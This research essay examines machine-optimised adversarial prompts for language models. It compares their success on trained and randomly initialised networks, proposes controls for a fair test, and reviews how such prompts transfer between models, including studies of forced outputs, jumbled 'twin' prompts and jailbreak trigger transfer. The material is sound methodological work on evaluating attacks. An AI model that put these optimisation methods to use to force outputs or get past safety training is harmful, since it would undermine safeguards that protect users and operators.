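Training can even make reprogramming impossible. Englert and Lazić consider the same kind of network after very long training on two classes that are particularly easy to separate. Its units end up pointing in at most two directions. If the output labels are fixed in advance and d is large, no pattern can do much better than guessing on about half of all possible templates. They leave testing whether long training has this effect in practice to future experiments.

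### What carries over to language

The attack on the linear classifier depends on changing thousands of input values slightly. Daniely and Schacham show that an attacker who may change only a few must make much larger changes. Suppose that every pixel value lies between −1 and 1 and no weight is larger than 1/√d in magnitude. To lower the output by 1 when d = 10,000, an attacker who changes only five pixels must move them by an average of at least 20, which is ten times the width of the allowed range. An attacker who keeps every pixel within the range must change at least 50 of them.

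Free vectors can be changed in small steps, as pixels can, but a token can only be swapped for another token. In an untrained network with 768 numbers per embedding, as in the smallest GPT-2, the nearest of some 50,000 other tokens is typically about 1.3 embedding lengths away. A shift of the kind used on images would be about 1/√768, or 3.6%, of the length. The theorems about short distances therefore don't cover token swaps.

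But the lack of small steps can't be the whole reason token prompts fail on random weights. Suppose a linear classifier added up a random contribution from each of 50 tokens in a text, and the total was about 1 in size. The best of 50,000 tokens would contribute about 0.6, so replacing two ordinary tokens would usually be enough to flip the sign.

There are further obstacles to attacking an untrained language model. The attack has to raise the wanted token's score above those of about 50,000 others, rather than just flip the sign of an output. Untrained attention also roughly averages over the text, so a few well-chosen tokens may have little influence on the answer.

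There is less evidence on text classifiers. According to Englert and Lazić, Neekhara and colleagues reprogrammed such classifiers in 2019 and got significantly worse results with random weights than with trained ones. Englert and Lazić suggest that poor scaling may also have contributed to this result.

An experiment with images could isolate the effect of small steps. One could search for a reprogramming frame for an untrained classifier, built only from a fixed set of 50,000 random patches, the way a token prompt is built from a fixed vocabulary. If the frame still made the network sort digits, the failure of token prompts would have to come mainly from the transformer or the task.

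## Making the comparison between trained and random weights fair

Reprogramming failed on some untrained image classifiers until Englert and Lazić recalibrated them and changed the search settings. Token prompts may have failed on untrained BERT and OPT for a similar reason. Researchers developed the search methods on trained networks, whose weights differ from initial ones in size as well as in content.

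Researchers who study how networks work internally have faced a similar problem. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested maps that highlight the pixels a classifier supposedly relied on. They made a map for a trained network, then replaced the weights with random ones and made the map again. A map that stays the same can't reflect anything the network learned. Maps from the Guided Backpropagation method hardly changed and looked much like the output of an edge detector, which needs no trained model. Maps based on the plain gradient did change.

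Sometimes the result depended on how Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps. With another method, integrated gradients, the maps from trained and partly random networks still resembled each other when the comparison ignored each pixel's sign, which shows whether the pixel counted for or against the answer. When the signs were included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. A prompt experiment should likewise record other measures besides accuracy, such as the loss and the rank of the wanted token.

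A fair test of machine-optimised prompts takes seven steps. Researchers have already partly applied three of them to such prompts, by checking a search against known solutions (step 2), re-initialising only the embeddings (step 4) and using several random initialisations (step 7). The other four are proposals for language models, based on work in related areas.

### Step 1: retune the search

Kervadec and colleagues used the same search settings on trained and untrained OPT-1.3b, but the two models may need different settings. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) suggests that randomising a network's weights may make its output less smooth and its gradients noisier.

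An untrained network also spreads its probability almost evenly across tokens. Suppose the embeddings of OPT-1.3b start with a standard deviation of 0.006, the value its developers give for their initial weights. The network normalises its final vector to a length of about 45, so the scores of the 50,265 tokens typically differ by only about 0.3, and nearly every token has a probability close to 1 in 50,265. Even the best possible final vector for "Europe", which points along that word's embedding, gives the word a score of only 0.006 × 2,048 ≈ 12.3 and a probability of about 81%. If success meant a probability above 90%, no prompt could succeed on this network. Success should therefore mean that the wanted token ranks first.

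For both trained and random weights, the experimenter should try step sizes across several powers of ten, longer runs, more random starts and larger shortlists of tokens. Both should get the same number of trials, since extra trials would give one network an unfair advantage. The final results should come from targets not used to choose these settings.

Examining how each search progressed also helps. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) proposes six measures that use the course of the optimisation to detect when a search for adversarial images has failed. In a prompt search, a loss that never changes suggests a vanishing gradient or a step size that is far too small.

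### Step 2: plant a prompt that works

Even a well-tuned search may miss prompts that exist, so it should be tested on a problem with a known solution. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) did this in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* for image classifiers that other researchers had presented as resistant to attack. They kept all the layers except the last and trained a new last layer that guaranteed an adversarial example within the permitted distance of each image. For 11 of 13 published defences, the search used in the original evaluation failed this test. Stronger attacks had already broken nine of the 11, and Zimmermann and colleagues showed that the other two could also be broken.

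*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) applies the same idea to token prompts on trained GPT-2. It ran the model on a very large number of prompts and chose as targets outputs that occurred about once in a million. Any prompt that produced the target counted, not only the original. The better of two searches still failed on nearly 90% of the targets.

The design should carry over to random weights. The experimenter would feed an untrained network ten random tokens, record the next eight tokens it produces, and run the search for a prompt that forces that string. Since untrained networks can strongly favour certain tokens, some of these strings will be very easy to force. A comparison with random guessing, which Zimmermann and colleagues also used, shows how hard each target is. If one prompt in a million produces the target, 12,800 random guesses have about a 1.3% chance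 of finding one. Testing increasingly rare targets would show the point at which the search stops working.

If the search finds most planted prompts but never finds one that forces an ordinary sentence of the same length, then probably no such prompt exists on that network. If it fails on both, the experiment can't show whether such prompts exist. Hsu and Lai in effect ran this check for vector prompts. Their gradient search failed on a fully random network, even though they had built good prompts for that network from equations.

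This check is needed because a prompt search could reduce the loss a great deal and still never produce the target. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, which studied a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many separate features. They built artificial data from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of the four versions of the tool accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7 to 9% of the features.

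### Step 3: match the size of the weights

Training usually changes how large the weights are, and size alone can affect how a network responds to a prompt. In an untrained GPT-2 attention head, the highest-scoring token in the vocabulary would get about 7% of the attention among 50 ordinary tokens. Doubling the two weight matrices that produce the attention scores makes every score four times as large, and the same token then gets roughly 65%. A token prompt then has far more influence on the head, even though the head hasn't been trained.

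There are two ways to build a random network whose weights match the trained ones in size. The first is to draw each matrix from a normal distribution with the mean and variance of the trained matrix. *Transfusion* (2019) used this method on networks for medical images. They then learned much faster than from an ordinary random start, though small networks benefited less. The second is to shuffle the trained values within each matrix, which also preserves any unusually large values.

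*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary initial weights with the first kind of matched weights. Heap and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders, the tool that Korznikov and colleagues tested, to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Random networks scored close to trained ones on several common measures of quality, especially among the larger models. Networks with matched weights resembled the trained models more than networks with initial weights did. Heap and colleagues suspect that the size of the weights explains this.

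In other experiments, the size of the weights explained little. In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) first trained small transformers on simple rule-based sequences, such as balanced brackets, and then on tasks such as retrieval and arithmetic. The first stage often helped a great deal, but accuracy fell sharply when they shuffled the weights within each layer before the second stage. Shuffling changes the arrangement of the weights but not their sizes, so the benefit depended on the arrangement. The effect of token prompts could depend on it too.

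Trained embeddings differ in length from token to token, but shuffling values across the whole embedding matrix makes the lengths nearly equal. Shuffling each token's values separately keeps the original lengths.

Ordinary initial weights are still needed alongside matched weights, because they show whether a prompt could work before training. Matched weights show only whether the size of trained weights is enough to make it work. The initialisation method may matter too. *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?* (2021) looked for useful subnetworks by removing weights from a random transformer, and the results got worse when the weights came from a different standard distribution.

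### Step 4: re-initialise one part at a time

If a prompt works on trained weights and fails on random ones, the next question is which trained weights it needs. Adebayo and colleagues randomised their networks one layer after another, starting at the output. In separate tests, they randomised a single layer and left the rest alone.

Zhong and colleagues ran a control of this type on BERT, in which only the embeddings were random. Token prompts scored 57.5% on the continent task and 26.5% on native languages, compared with 0% on both when all the weights were random. In both tasks, every correct prediction was the most common answer.

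BERT's trained layers were therefore enough for a token search to force a common answer, at least on some relations. Learned associations between particular words can't explain this, but copying could, if the search was allowed to put the answer in the prompt. The size of the trained weights could also have helped, so this control should include a version with shuffled layers.

When a prompt fails on a partly random network, the failure can be hard to interpret. Each layer works on the output of the one before, so a single random layer may feed noise to all the later ones. A prompt that still works didn't need the trained weights that were replaced, but one that stops working may have needed them, or the remaining parts of the network may no longer work together.

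*What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images* (2022) keeps the trained weights up to a chosen block and fills the later blocks with random weights of the same mean and variance, so that a difference in size doesn't add to the damage. Jiang and colleagues instead transferred only one type of layer, either the attention layers or the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. For a network first trained to copy sequences and then tested on retrieval, keeping only the attention layers gave an accuracy 80 percentage points higher than keeping everything. However, they then trained the whole network, so the random layers could adapt to the transferred ones. In a prompt search the weights stay fixed, so a mismatch between the random and trained layers remains.

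### Step 5: follow the prompts through training

Comparing the first and last weights doesn't show when during training prompts begin to work. Snapshots of the Pythia models' weights from training are public, including the initial weights that Heap and colleagues used. One could search for new prompts on each snapshot and plot the success rate. Each snapshot needs its own search because a prompt found on the final weights might fail on earlier ones only because it was fitted to the final weights.

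When adversarial prompts begin to work during training could suggest why they work. If prompts that force a single word begin to work when the model has learned only which words are common, they probably don't depend on any understanding of sentences. If they begin to work when the model starts copying earlier words, copying is the better explanation. Testing this would require measuring these abilities on the same training snapshots as the prompts. But many things change at once during training, so even if prompts begin to work just as an ability appears, that doesn't prove the ability is the cause.

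Shuffling the weights in each snapshot would help to separate the effect of their size from the effect of their arrangement. *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training* (2020) shuffled the weights within each layer of image networks after 500 and after 2,000 training steps. Networks trained from the shuffled weights did no better than networks trained from the original initialisation, so the arrangement already mattered after 500 steps. If prompts worked on a language model's snapshot after 500 steps but failed on a shuffled copy, their success would also depend on the arrangement. If they worked on both, the size of the weights would be enough to explain their success.

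### Step 6: change what the network learns from

A prompt that depends on trained weights doesn't necessarily depend on weights trained on language. Adebayo and colleagues made a similar distinction by training image classifiers on randomly reassigned labels. The networks memorised more than 95% of the training labels but could only guess on new images, so they had been trained without learning to recognise anything.

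Training on sequences other than language can teach a transformer useful general skills. Jiang and colleagues found that training on balanced brackets raised accuracy on a later retrieval task from 10% to 98%. The advantage disappeared when they shuffled the symbols in the first stage. *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning* (2026) reports that models trained first on synthetic grammars, music or some cellular automata (rows of cells that change by a fixed rule) needed smaller changes to their attention weights when they later learned language. Prompts might rely on such skills even in a model never trained on language.

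To test this, one could train four copies of the same initial network for the same number of steps:

- The first copy learns from ordinary text.
- The second learns from the same text with the tokens shuffled across the whole collection, which leaves only their frequencies.
- The third learns from text shuffled within each document. It can still learn that "consecrated" and "bishop" tend to occur together, but not how sentences work.
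- The fourth learns from brackets, copied sequences or other rule-based data.

If one-word forced strings become easy on the third copy but not on the second, associations between words are probably responsible. If they also become easy on the fourth, general skills such as copying may be enough. For a fair comparison, the fourth copy's data should use the whole vocabulary, with tokens assigned to symbols at random. Otherwise, most of its embeddings would hardly change in training, and the token search would have fewer useful tokens to choose from.

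This step takes the most compute because each condition needs a new training run, so it makes sense to start with small models. Jiang and colleagues used two-layer transformers to test individual skills.

### Step 7: use enough initialisations

Kervadec and colleagues tested three random initialisations. If a fraction p of all initialisations would allow the search to succeed, the chance that n of them all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still compatible with n failures at 95% confidence satisfies

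(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For three initialisations, the upper limit p is 63%, so three failures out of three are compatible with success on well over half of all initialisations. Ten failures out of ten lower the limit to 26%, and 30 out of 30 lower it to 9.5%. Getting it below 5% takes at least 59 failures without a success.

Reprogramming searches on untrained ResNet V2 152 failed on some random initialisations and succeeded on others, so testing only a few can miss the successes. If a fifth of initialisations allowed success, testing three at random would miss them all 51% of the time, while testing 30 would miss them all about 0.1% of the time.

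The sample size is the number of separately drawn networks, so a thousand searches on the same three networks still cover only three initialisations. Running several searches per network is still useful, because a single search may fail through an unlucky start. If the search finds only half of the planted prompts in step 2, and other prompts are about as hard to find, failures on 30 networks are consistent with up to 19% of initialisations having a working prompt, rather than 9.5%.

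Untrained networks take almost no compute to create, so a comparison can include 30 of them. Trained networks are harder to replicate because most large models come from a single training run, and a result on one run may not hold for another. Small models can be trained repeatedly, and Jiang and colleagues used ten random seeds for each of their small experiments. Models trained from different seeds are also useful for testing whether prompts transfer between models.

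### What each outcome would show

The table shows the conclusion each outcome would support for one kind of prompt and one kind of target. Every row except the first applies only if the search finds most planted prompts.

| Outcome | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The search fails on random weights and also misses the planted prompts | None about whether working prompts exist, because the search is too weak |
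| It succeeds about equally often on trained and initial weights | This kind of steering doesn't need training |
| It reaches only the majority baseline on initial weights and exceeds it on trained ones | Forcing a common answer doesn't need training, but the correct answers beyond it do |
| It fails on initial weights but succeeds on shuffled trained weights | The size of trained weights is enough, and their arrangement isn't needed |
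| It fails on initial and shuffled weights but succeeds on trained ones | The arrangement that training produced matters |
| It succeeds with random embeddings but fails with random layers | Learned embeddings aren't needed, and the trained layers probably are |
| It succeeds after training on brackets or other rule-based data | Some training may be needed, but training on language isn't |
| It succeeds only after training on ordinary text | Of the kinds of data tested, only ordinary text is enough |
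| It fails on all of 30 initialisations | At 95% confidence, it would succeed on at most about 10% of them |

Many results will fall between these rows. Suppose a search finds prompts that make 9 of 30 untrained networks and 27 of 30 trained ones output a given string. Prompts for that string would then exist without training, but training would make them much easier to find or more common. The success rate on untrained networks would also be uncertain, since 9 out of 30 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 49%.

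For token prompts, the published controls on OPT-1.3b and BERT come closest to the first row, because nobody has reported a planted check on those untrained networks. For vector prompts, the controls on BERT fit the third row, because a successful search is evidence that prompts exist even without a planted check.

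## Testing whether a prompt found on one model works on another

Transfer between models gives indirect evidence about the role of training, without a search for prompts on a model with random weights. Researchers find a prompt on one trained model and run it unchanged on another. If the two models started from independently drawn weights, they shared only their design before training, so a prompt that works on both probably exploits something both learned.

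### Why transfer points to training

Suppose a search on an untrained network, A, finds a token prompt that makes "Europe" more probable. Someone then tries the prompt on B, an untrained network with the same architecture but different random weights. Because random initialisation favours no token over another, the prompt makes "Europe" no more probable, averaged over all draws of B, than any other string with the same pattern of repeated tokens would.

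A prompt could transfer between untrained models if it works by copying. An untrained network that uses the same embeddings for input and output, as BERT and GPT-2 do, may tend to repeat the token it has just read, whatever its random weights. If the target output is "Europe", a prompt ending in "Europe" could then work on several such networks, so a clean test has to exclude the target's tokens from the prompt.

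Unless it works by copying, a token prompt that reliably outperforms random tokens on independently initialised networks must exploit something they all learned in training. This could be an association between two words or a more general skill, such as looking up an earlier item in the text.

Failure to transfer is much less informative than success, because different causes can produce the same result. The prompt may exploit the first model's random initial weights, which would have nothing to do with training. It may also exploit something that only the first model learned, such as an odd use of a rare token, in which case it depends entirely on training.

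A vector prompt found on one model will almost certainly fail on another. If we reorder the 768 numbers in each of a trained network's embeddings, in the same way throughout the network, and adjust every weight matrix to match, the new network gives exactly the same output for every text, so token prompts still work. But a vector prompt from the original network now has its numbers in the wrong places and will generally fail. Nothing makes two separately trained networks use the same order, so a vector prompt can fail to transfer between them even if they have learned exactly the same things.

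### Factual prompts on 15 models

Rakotonirina, Dessì and colleagues (2023), in *Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?*, tested transfer on 15 models from the BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2, BART and T5 families, with 60 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They used AutoPrompt to find a five-token prompt for each of LAMA's 41 relations, then ran the prompts on the other models. The test used only the 25,358 facts whose answers were in every model's vocabulary. The majority baseline on these facts is 26.9%.

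Prompts found on BERT-base, the smaller original BERT model, reached 50.1% accuracy on that model and averaged 25.2% on the 14 others. On those 14, prompts tested on the same model they were found on averaged between 31% and 32%, and human prompts averaged 21.1%. The table gives the percentage accuracy on seven of the 14.

| Model tested | Prompts found on BERT-base | Prompts found on the model itself | Human prompts |
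|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 47.0 | 49.5 | 35.8 |
| DistilBERT | 15.8 | 29.8 | 6.8 |
| RoBERTa-large | 37.8 | 44.1 | 31.6 |
| BART-large | 26.7 | 26.6 | 27.1 |
| T5-large | 32.3 | 42.0 | 28.2 |
| GPT-2 (smallest) | 4.7 | 11.4 | 7.2 |
| GPT-2 XL | 18.3 | 15.4 | 17.0 |

The prompts from BERT-base beat the human prompts on 12 of the 14 other models, so they contain something useful to networks with different weights. But they beat the majority baseline on only seven. As in the experiments on BERT, they may work partly by making a model more likely to give a common answer. Even that effect would depend on training, since token prompts couldn't make an untrained BERT give a common answer.

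The prompts from BERT-base did better on GPT-2 large and GPT-2 XL than the prompts the search had found on those models, so the search had missed better prompts on both. On GPT-2 large, the BERT-base prompts scored 18.0%, against 12.9% for the model's own.

Rakotonirina and colleagues then changed AutoPrompt to use two models. One uses its gradient to propose token swaps, and the other picks the best of them. With BERT-base proposing and T5-large picking, average accuracy on the 13 models not used in the search rose from 24.7% to 27.4%, with gains on 11 of them. Accuracy on BERT-base itself fell from 50.1% to 41.1%. Some of the original score probably came from peculiarities of BERT-base that T5-large doesn't share, although having T5-large pick the swaps also makes the search less suited to BERT-base. The choice of models matters a good deal, since pairing T5-large with GPT-2 medium gave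 an average of 16.0% over all 15 models, compared with 18.9% for T5-large alone.

The prompts from the BERT–T5 pair look much like the others. They contain slightly more real English words (86.0% against 81.7% for BERT-base alone), depend less on their last token, and keep more of their accuracy when their tokens are shuffled (27.9% against 23.0%).

None of these features reliably predicts transfer. Prompts from BERT-base and GPT-2 medium contain even more real words (88.6%), but transfer hardly better than those from BERT-base alone. T5-large's prompts are the least affected by shuffling, but they transfer badly. Rakotonirina and colleagues expected the prompts that transfer better to be closer in meaning to the human ones, but they were further away. The researchers don't claim that any of these features causes transfer.

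### Jumbled versions of ordinary requests

Getting one-word facts right is a narrow test. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, searched instead for token prompts that reproduce the whole effect of an ordinary request. They measure the difference between the original prompt p* and a candidate p by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(p* ‖ p) = E[log P(d | p*) − log P(d | p)],

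averaged over texts d that the model generates from p*. It is 0 if both prompts give every text the same probability. In practice, the program generates 100 texts from the original prompt and looks for the string that makes them most probable. Since P(d | p*) doesn't depend on p, this amounts to minimising the loss for a forced string, summed over 100 strings.

One request asked for an opinion on the problems that AI could cause. Its jumbled "twin" had a divergence of 4.3 on Vicuna-7B. Melamed and colleagues also showed the generated texts to GPT-4 and asked it to guess the prompt. GPT-4 guessed a sensible English question, which had a divergence of 14.0. With natural logarithms, these divergences mean that a typical text was about 70 times less probable after the twin than after the original request, and about a million times less probable after GPT-4's question.

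They then ran 100 twins found on Vicuna on 14 models, including Vicuna itself, and had GPT-4 rate from 1 to 3 whether each response answered the original request. Vicuna-7B got the top rating for 71 of the 100. Gemini Pro got it for 75, GPT-4 for 62 and Claude 3 Haiku for 36. The other ten models got it for 53 to 71.

This seems to be strong transfer, but the search started from GPT-4's readable guesses, and many twins keep important words from them. One twin is almost word for word the question GPT-4 suggested. A capable model can probably work out a request from a few such words, which may be why Gemini Pro did slightly better than the model the search ran on.

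*Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* includes a control that helps separate the effect of the search from the effect of words left over from the original text. The search started with the words of a short text about invented people or things, shuffled and with some punctuation added. It then looked for a jumbled string from which both Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B could reconstruct the text. Five other models answered plain English questions about the texts. They got 98% right with the original texts, 80% with the strings the search found, and 54% with the shuffled words the search started from.

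The models could therefore get more than half of the correct answers from the shuffled words alone. The search added another 26 points, on models that were not used in it. For simple arithmetic problems, the corresponding scores were 88%, 54% and 27%. Before any chat training, Llama-3-8B, given eight worked examples, solved 42% of the arithmetic problems with the strings and 87% with ordinary text. Pretraining is therefore enough to produce some of the effect.

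Prompts transfer less well when the second model has to produce exactly the same output. *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (2023) took 100 three-token prompts that made GPT-2 produce particular two-token insults and ran them on GPT-3. Only 4% gave the same output, but 50% gave the same first token. Since each model has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, even 4% is far above chance. But some of the prompts were openings of English sentences, which two models trained on English would tend to continue in similar ways.

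Later results are less favourable to transfer. In 2024, Rakotonirina and colleagues, who studied forced strings, still called machine-optimised prompts transferable "at least to some degree". For jailbreaks, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2025) found poor and inconsistent transfer among 13 open models. Chat models differ in the safety training that a jailbreak has to overcome, so these failures don't show that the prompts are independent of training.

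Readable prompts can also fail to transfer. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) optimised structured system prompts for 11 models on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Moving a prompt to another model lowered accuracy by 1.4% on average, and the second model gave the same answer with and without the prompt in 90.4% of cases. These prompts are adapted to the errors of one trained model, so their failure on other models is not evidence that they would work on random weights.

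### Translating vector prompts

Rakotonirina and colleagues also moved OptiPrompt's vectors between seven models whose embeddings each have 768 numbers. The vectors scored between 40% and 48% on the model they were found for and below 5% on other models, except between a large model and a smaller one trained to imitate it. Replacing each vector with the nearest token, so that other models could read the prompt as text, doesn't help. When the vectors found for BERT-base were replaced this way, accuracy on BERT-base itself fell from 48.3% to 1.2%.

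Su, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *On Transferability of Prompt Tuning for Natural Language Processing*, trained a small network, the projector, to translate vector prompts from RoBERTa-large into prompts for T5-XXL, a model with 11 billion parameters. The projector takes all the source vectors P as one long list and computes

P′ = W₂ σ(W₁P + b₁) + b₂,

where W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ are its adjustable weights and σ is a simple nonlinear function. Su and colleagues tried two ways of training it. In one, the projector learned to bring P′ close to a prompt already tuned on T5 for the same task. This worked on that task but gave chance-level results on nearly all others. In the other, it learned to make T5 solve a training task with P′.

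When the second method's projector was trained on laptop reviews, a translated prompt for restaurant reviews classified 85.7% of them correctly, compared with 88.1% for a prompt tuned directly on T5 and 17.0% for random vectors. On MNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, a prompt translated by the same projector got 32.4%, close to the 31.8% for random vectors. A projector trained on MNLI reached 88.2% on SNLI, a similar task, but did no better than random vectors on most of the review tasks.

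These results are weak evidence that useful information passed from RoBERTa to T5. Su and colleagues also found that, within one model, a prompt tuned for one kind of review often works for another. A projector that ignored its input and always produced a good laptop-review prompt for T5 could therefore do well on restaurant reviews. Giving the projector random vectors, or a RoBERTa prompt for an unrelated task, would test this. If the output still worked on restaurant reviews, the useful information would have come from the projector's training.

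### Shared text, tokenisers and ancestors

Even when a token prompt clearly transfers, it can be hard to tell which property shared by the models is responsible. Most language models are trained on overlapping collections of web pages, books and Wikipedia articles. If the word "headquartered" in a prompt makes two models output the name of a city, the simplest explanation is that both were trained on many sentences in which a city follows that word.

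The 15 models allow a rough check on whether the particular training text matters. BERT was trained on Wikipedia and books, and its prompts worked much better on RoBERTa, whose training data included both, than on GPT-2, which was trained on other web pages. But prompts from BERT-base scored 31.7% on DistilRoBERTa, which was trained on an open recreation of GPT-2's web pages, and 4.7% on the smallest GPT-2, so the difference in text can't be the whole reason. DistilRoBERTa fills in blanks, as BERT does, whereas GPT-2 only continues a text. DistilRoBERTa was also trained to imitate RoBERTa, whose training data included Wikipedia.

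The tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, can help or hinder transfer. AutoPrompt often joins pieces of words into strings such as "slalomgraphers". Another model's tokeniser may split such a string differently, so that model receives different tokens from those the search chose. The prompt can then fail for reasons unrelated to what either model learned. Models with the same tokeniser and similar data tend to have the same rare, poorly trained tokens, which could help a prompt to transfer. However, models that share a tokeniser can still respond differently to the same prompt. BERT's prompts work far better on RoBERTa than on GPT-2, although RoBERTa and GPT-2 split text in practically the same way.

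Common ancestry is a more serious problem, because the argument assumes independent starting weights. DistilBERT and DistilRoBERTa are smaller models trained to imitate BERT and RoBERTa (a process called distillation), and according to Rakotonirina and colleagues, they probably inherited their initial embeddings from the larger models. Vector prompts moved between a distilled model and its original scored 34%, 40% and 41% in three of the four directions, and 12% in the fourth. They almost never worked between unrelated models. Testing only related pairs would therefore lead to the wrong conclusion that vector prompts transfer well.

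Many chat models are related. Llama-2-7B-chat and the version of Vicuna-7B that Melamed and colleagues used were both fine-tuned from LLaMA-2-7B, so a prompt that works on both may exploit pretrained weights they inherited from it. Vicuna was also trained on conversations with ChatGPT, which could make its responses resemble GPT-3.5's.

How closely the models were related, though, made little visible difference to the twins' ratings. Llama-2-7B-chat and the separately pretrained 13-billion-parameter version each got the top rating for 64 twins, and Gemini Pro, from another company, got the top rating for more than 64. This fits the idea that the twins work mainly through recognisable words, but a three-point scale may be too coarse to show an advantage from shared weights.

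### Models that differ only in their random seed

The cleanest test uses models that have the same architecture, tokeniser and training text but different random seeds, which determine the initial weights and the order of the text. If a prompt found on one of these models also works on another, neither the initial weights of one particular network nor a shared base model can be the reason.

Models suitable for testing whether prompts transfer between random seeds are public. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) released 25 versions of BERT-base that differ in their initial weights and in how the training data were shuffled. *PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) did the same for GPT-style models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. I know of no study dedicated to prompt transfer between seeds.

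In an appendix on combining several prompts, Rakotonirina and colleagues searched for token prompts on the MultiBERTs other than the first and ran them on the first. Accuracy on LAMA was 39.4%, compared with 35.2% for LPAQA's English prompts selected on the first model itself. Token prompts can therefore transfer between seeds and still beat good readable prompts. But they don't report a score for token prompts found on the first model, so we can't calculate how much accuracy dropped in the transfer. They may also have picked the best candidate for each relation, as LPAQA does, which would raise the 39.4%.

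Melamed and colleagues came close to this test with a different approach. They used seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, trained on the same text in the same order. Because the models differ in size, their initial weights also differ. For each model and each of 100 sentences, they searched for a twin without starting from readable text, then measured its divergence on all seven models.

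On every model, the twins found on that model did best. On the largest, the average divergence was 19.7 for its own twins, 21.4 for those from the 1.4-billion-parameter model and 28.5 for those from the smallest. Melamed and colleagues conclude that twins move well from large models to small ones but poorly in the other direction. (Among the 15 models in the factual tests, prompts from larger models tended to lose more accuracy when moved.)

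Their measure exaggerates the difference. It divides a twin's divergence on the new model by its divergence on the model it was found on, and small models tend to give lower divergences whatever the prompt. Twins from the largest model averaged 18.0 on the smallest, which is lower than the 19.7 on their own model but higher than the 13.3 that the smallest model's own twins reached. Compared with the new model's own twins, divergence was 4.7 higher for twins moved from the largest model to the smallest and 8.7 higher for twins moved the other way. Twins therefore did worse than the new model's own in both directions, and the gap was larger moving up. Judging how much of the effect survives in either direction would also require the divergence of an unrelated string on the same model.

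A test on PolyPythias could include that baseline from the start. The experimenter would search for prompts on one seed, run them on the other nine and compute

T = (L_random − L_moved) / (L_random − L_own),

where all three losses are averages on the receiving model. L_random is the loss with random tokens, L_moved with prompts from another seed and L_own with prompts found on the receiving model. If these were 10, 6 and 2, T would be 0.5, so half of the benefit would have survived the move. A T of 1 means that the moved prompts work as well as the model's own, and a T of 0 that they are no better than random tokens.

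Ordinary prompts need the same comparison, because models trained from different seeds don't respond identically to them either. Van der Wal and colleagues measured how often such models chose the same answers to multiple-choice questions, using Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. At the end of training, κ was about 0.5, which means two models would agree on about 62% of questions if each of four answers were chosen equally often. If a human prompt's effect varies just as much between seeds, a jumbled prompt's loss of effect doesn't show that it depends on anything unusual.

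Agreement between seeds peaked at about 0.7 after roughly 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps, and fell to its final level by about step 10,000. Machine-optimised prompts found early in training might also transfer better than those found later, because models at that stage rely mostly on how common each word is, which every seed learns in much the same way. PolyPythias includes 154 snapshots of each run, enough to check this.

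The first snapshot contains the initial weights, so the same files would also provide the random-weight control. On those weights, T should be about 0 once the target's own tokens are banned from the prompt, even if the search succeeds on each network separately. Ten seeds give 90 ordered pairs at each size, but only ten independent networks. Van der Wal and colleagues found that two of the ten runs at the largest size were outliers with sudden jumps in their loss, so the results for those two need to be checked separately.

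A high T on the final weights would mean that the prompts exploit something this architecture regularly learns from this text. If T were low, we would need the random-weight control to choose between two explanations. If the search failed on the initial weights, even though it found prompts planted there, the prompts would depend on training, but on details that differ from one run to the next. If the search succeeded as easily on the initial weights as on the trained ones, a low T would not be evidence that training mattered.

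## Judging whether these prompts are accidents of pretraining

Researchers describe machine-optimised prompts in ways that seem to conflict. Kervadec and colleagues attribute the prompts' success to "unforeseen side effects of pre-training". The following year, Rakotonirina and colleagues, from the same group, concluded that such prompts "emerge naturally from the way LMs process linguistic inputs in general". The title of *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* goes further. The disagreement comes partly from the experiments and partly from the word "accident", which can mean several things.

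### Three meanings of "accident"

Calling these prompts accidents of pretraining could mean that the trainers didn't intend them, that a second training run with another random seed wouldn't reproduce them, or that they are unconnected with how the model handles ordinary text. The papers don't define "accident" or separate these meanings, but the distinction is useful because each meaning calls for different evidence.

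If "accident" means "unintended", the prompts are almost certainly accidents. OPT's developers trained it to predict text, and nothing in that aim requires gibberish to make it name continents. Measurements on the network can't confirm or refute this, because it depends on what the developers were trying to do. The effect was not entirely unforeseen, since *AutoPrompt* had appeared two years before OPT. It may also come partly from an ability developers want, since a useful model has to cope with typing errors, missing words and messy web pages.

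Testing the prompts on models that differ only in their random seed would show whether they are peculiar to one training run. The little evidence there is suggests that token prompts partly transfer between such models. Models can also share a general weakness to these prompts even if the same strings don't work on all of them. For each of 17 open models, Melamed and colleagues (2025) searched for jumbled prompts that had the same effect as 1,200 ordinary ones. Depending on the model, between 532 and 1,156 of the jumbled prompts came close enough to the original's effect to keep, so such prompts exist for every model they tried.

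The papers' real disagreement is over the last meaning, that the prompts have no connection with ordinary text. Judging whether it applies requires evidence about what happens inside the network or how the prompts respond to changes.

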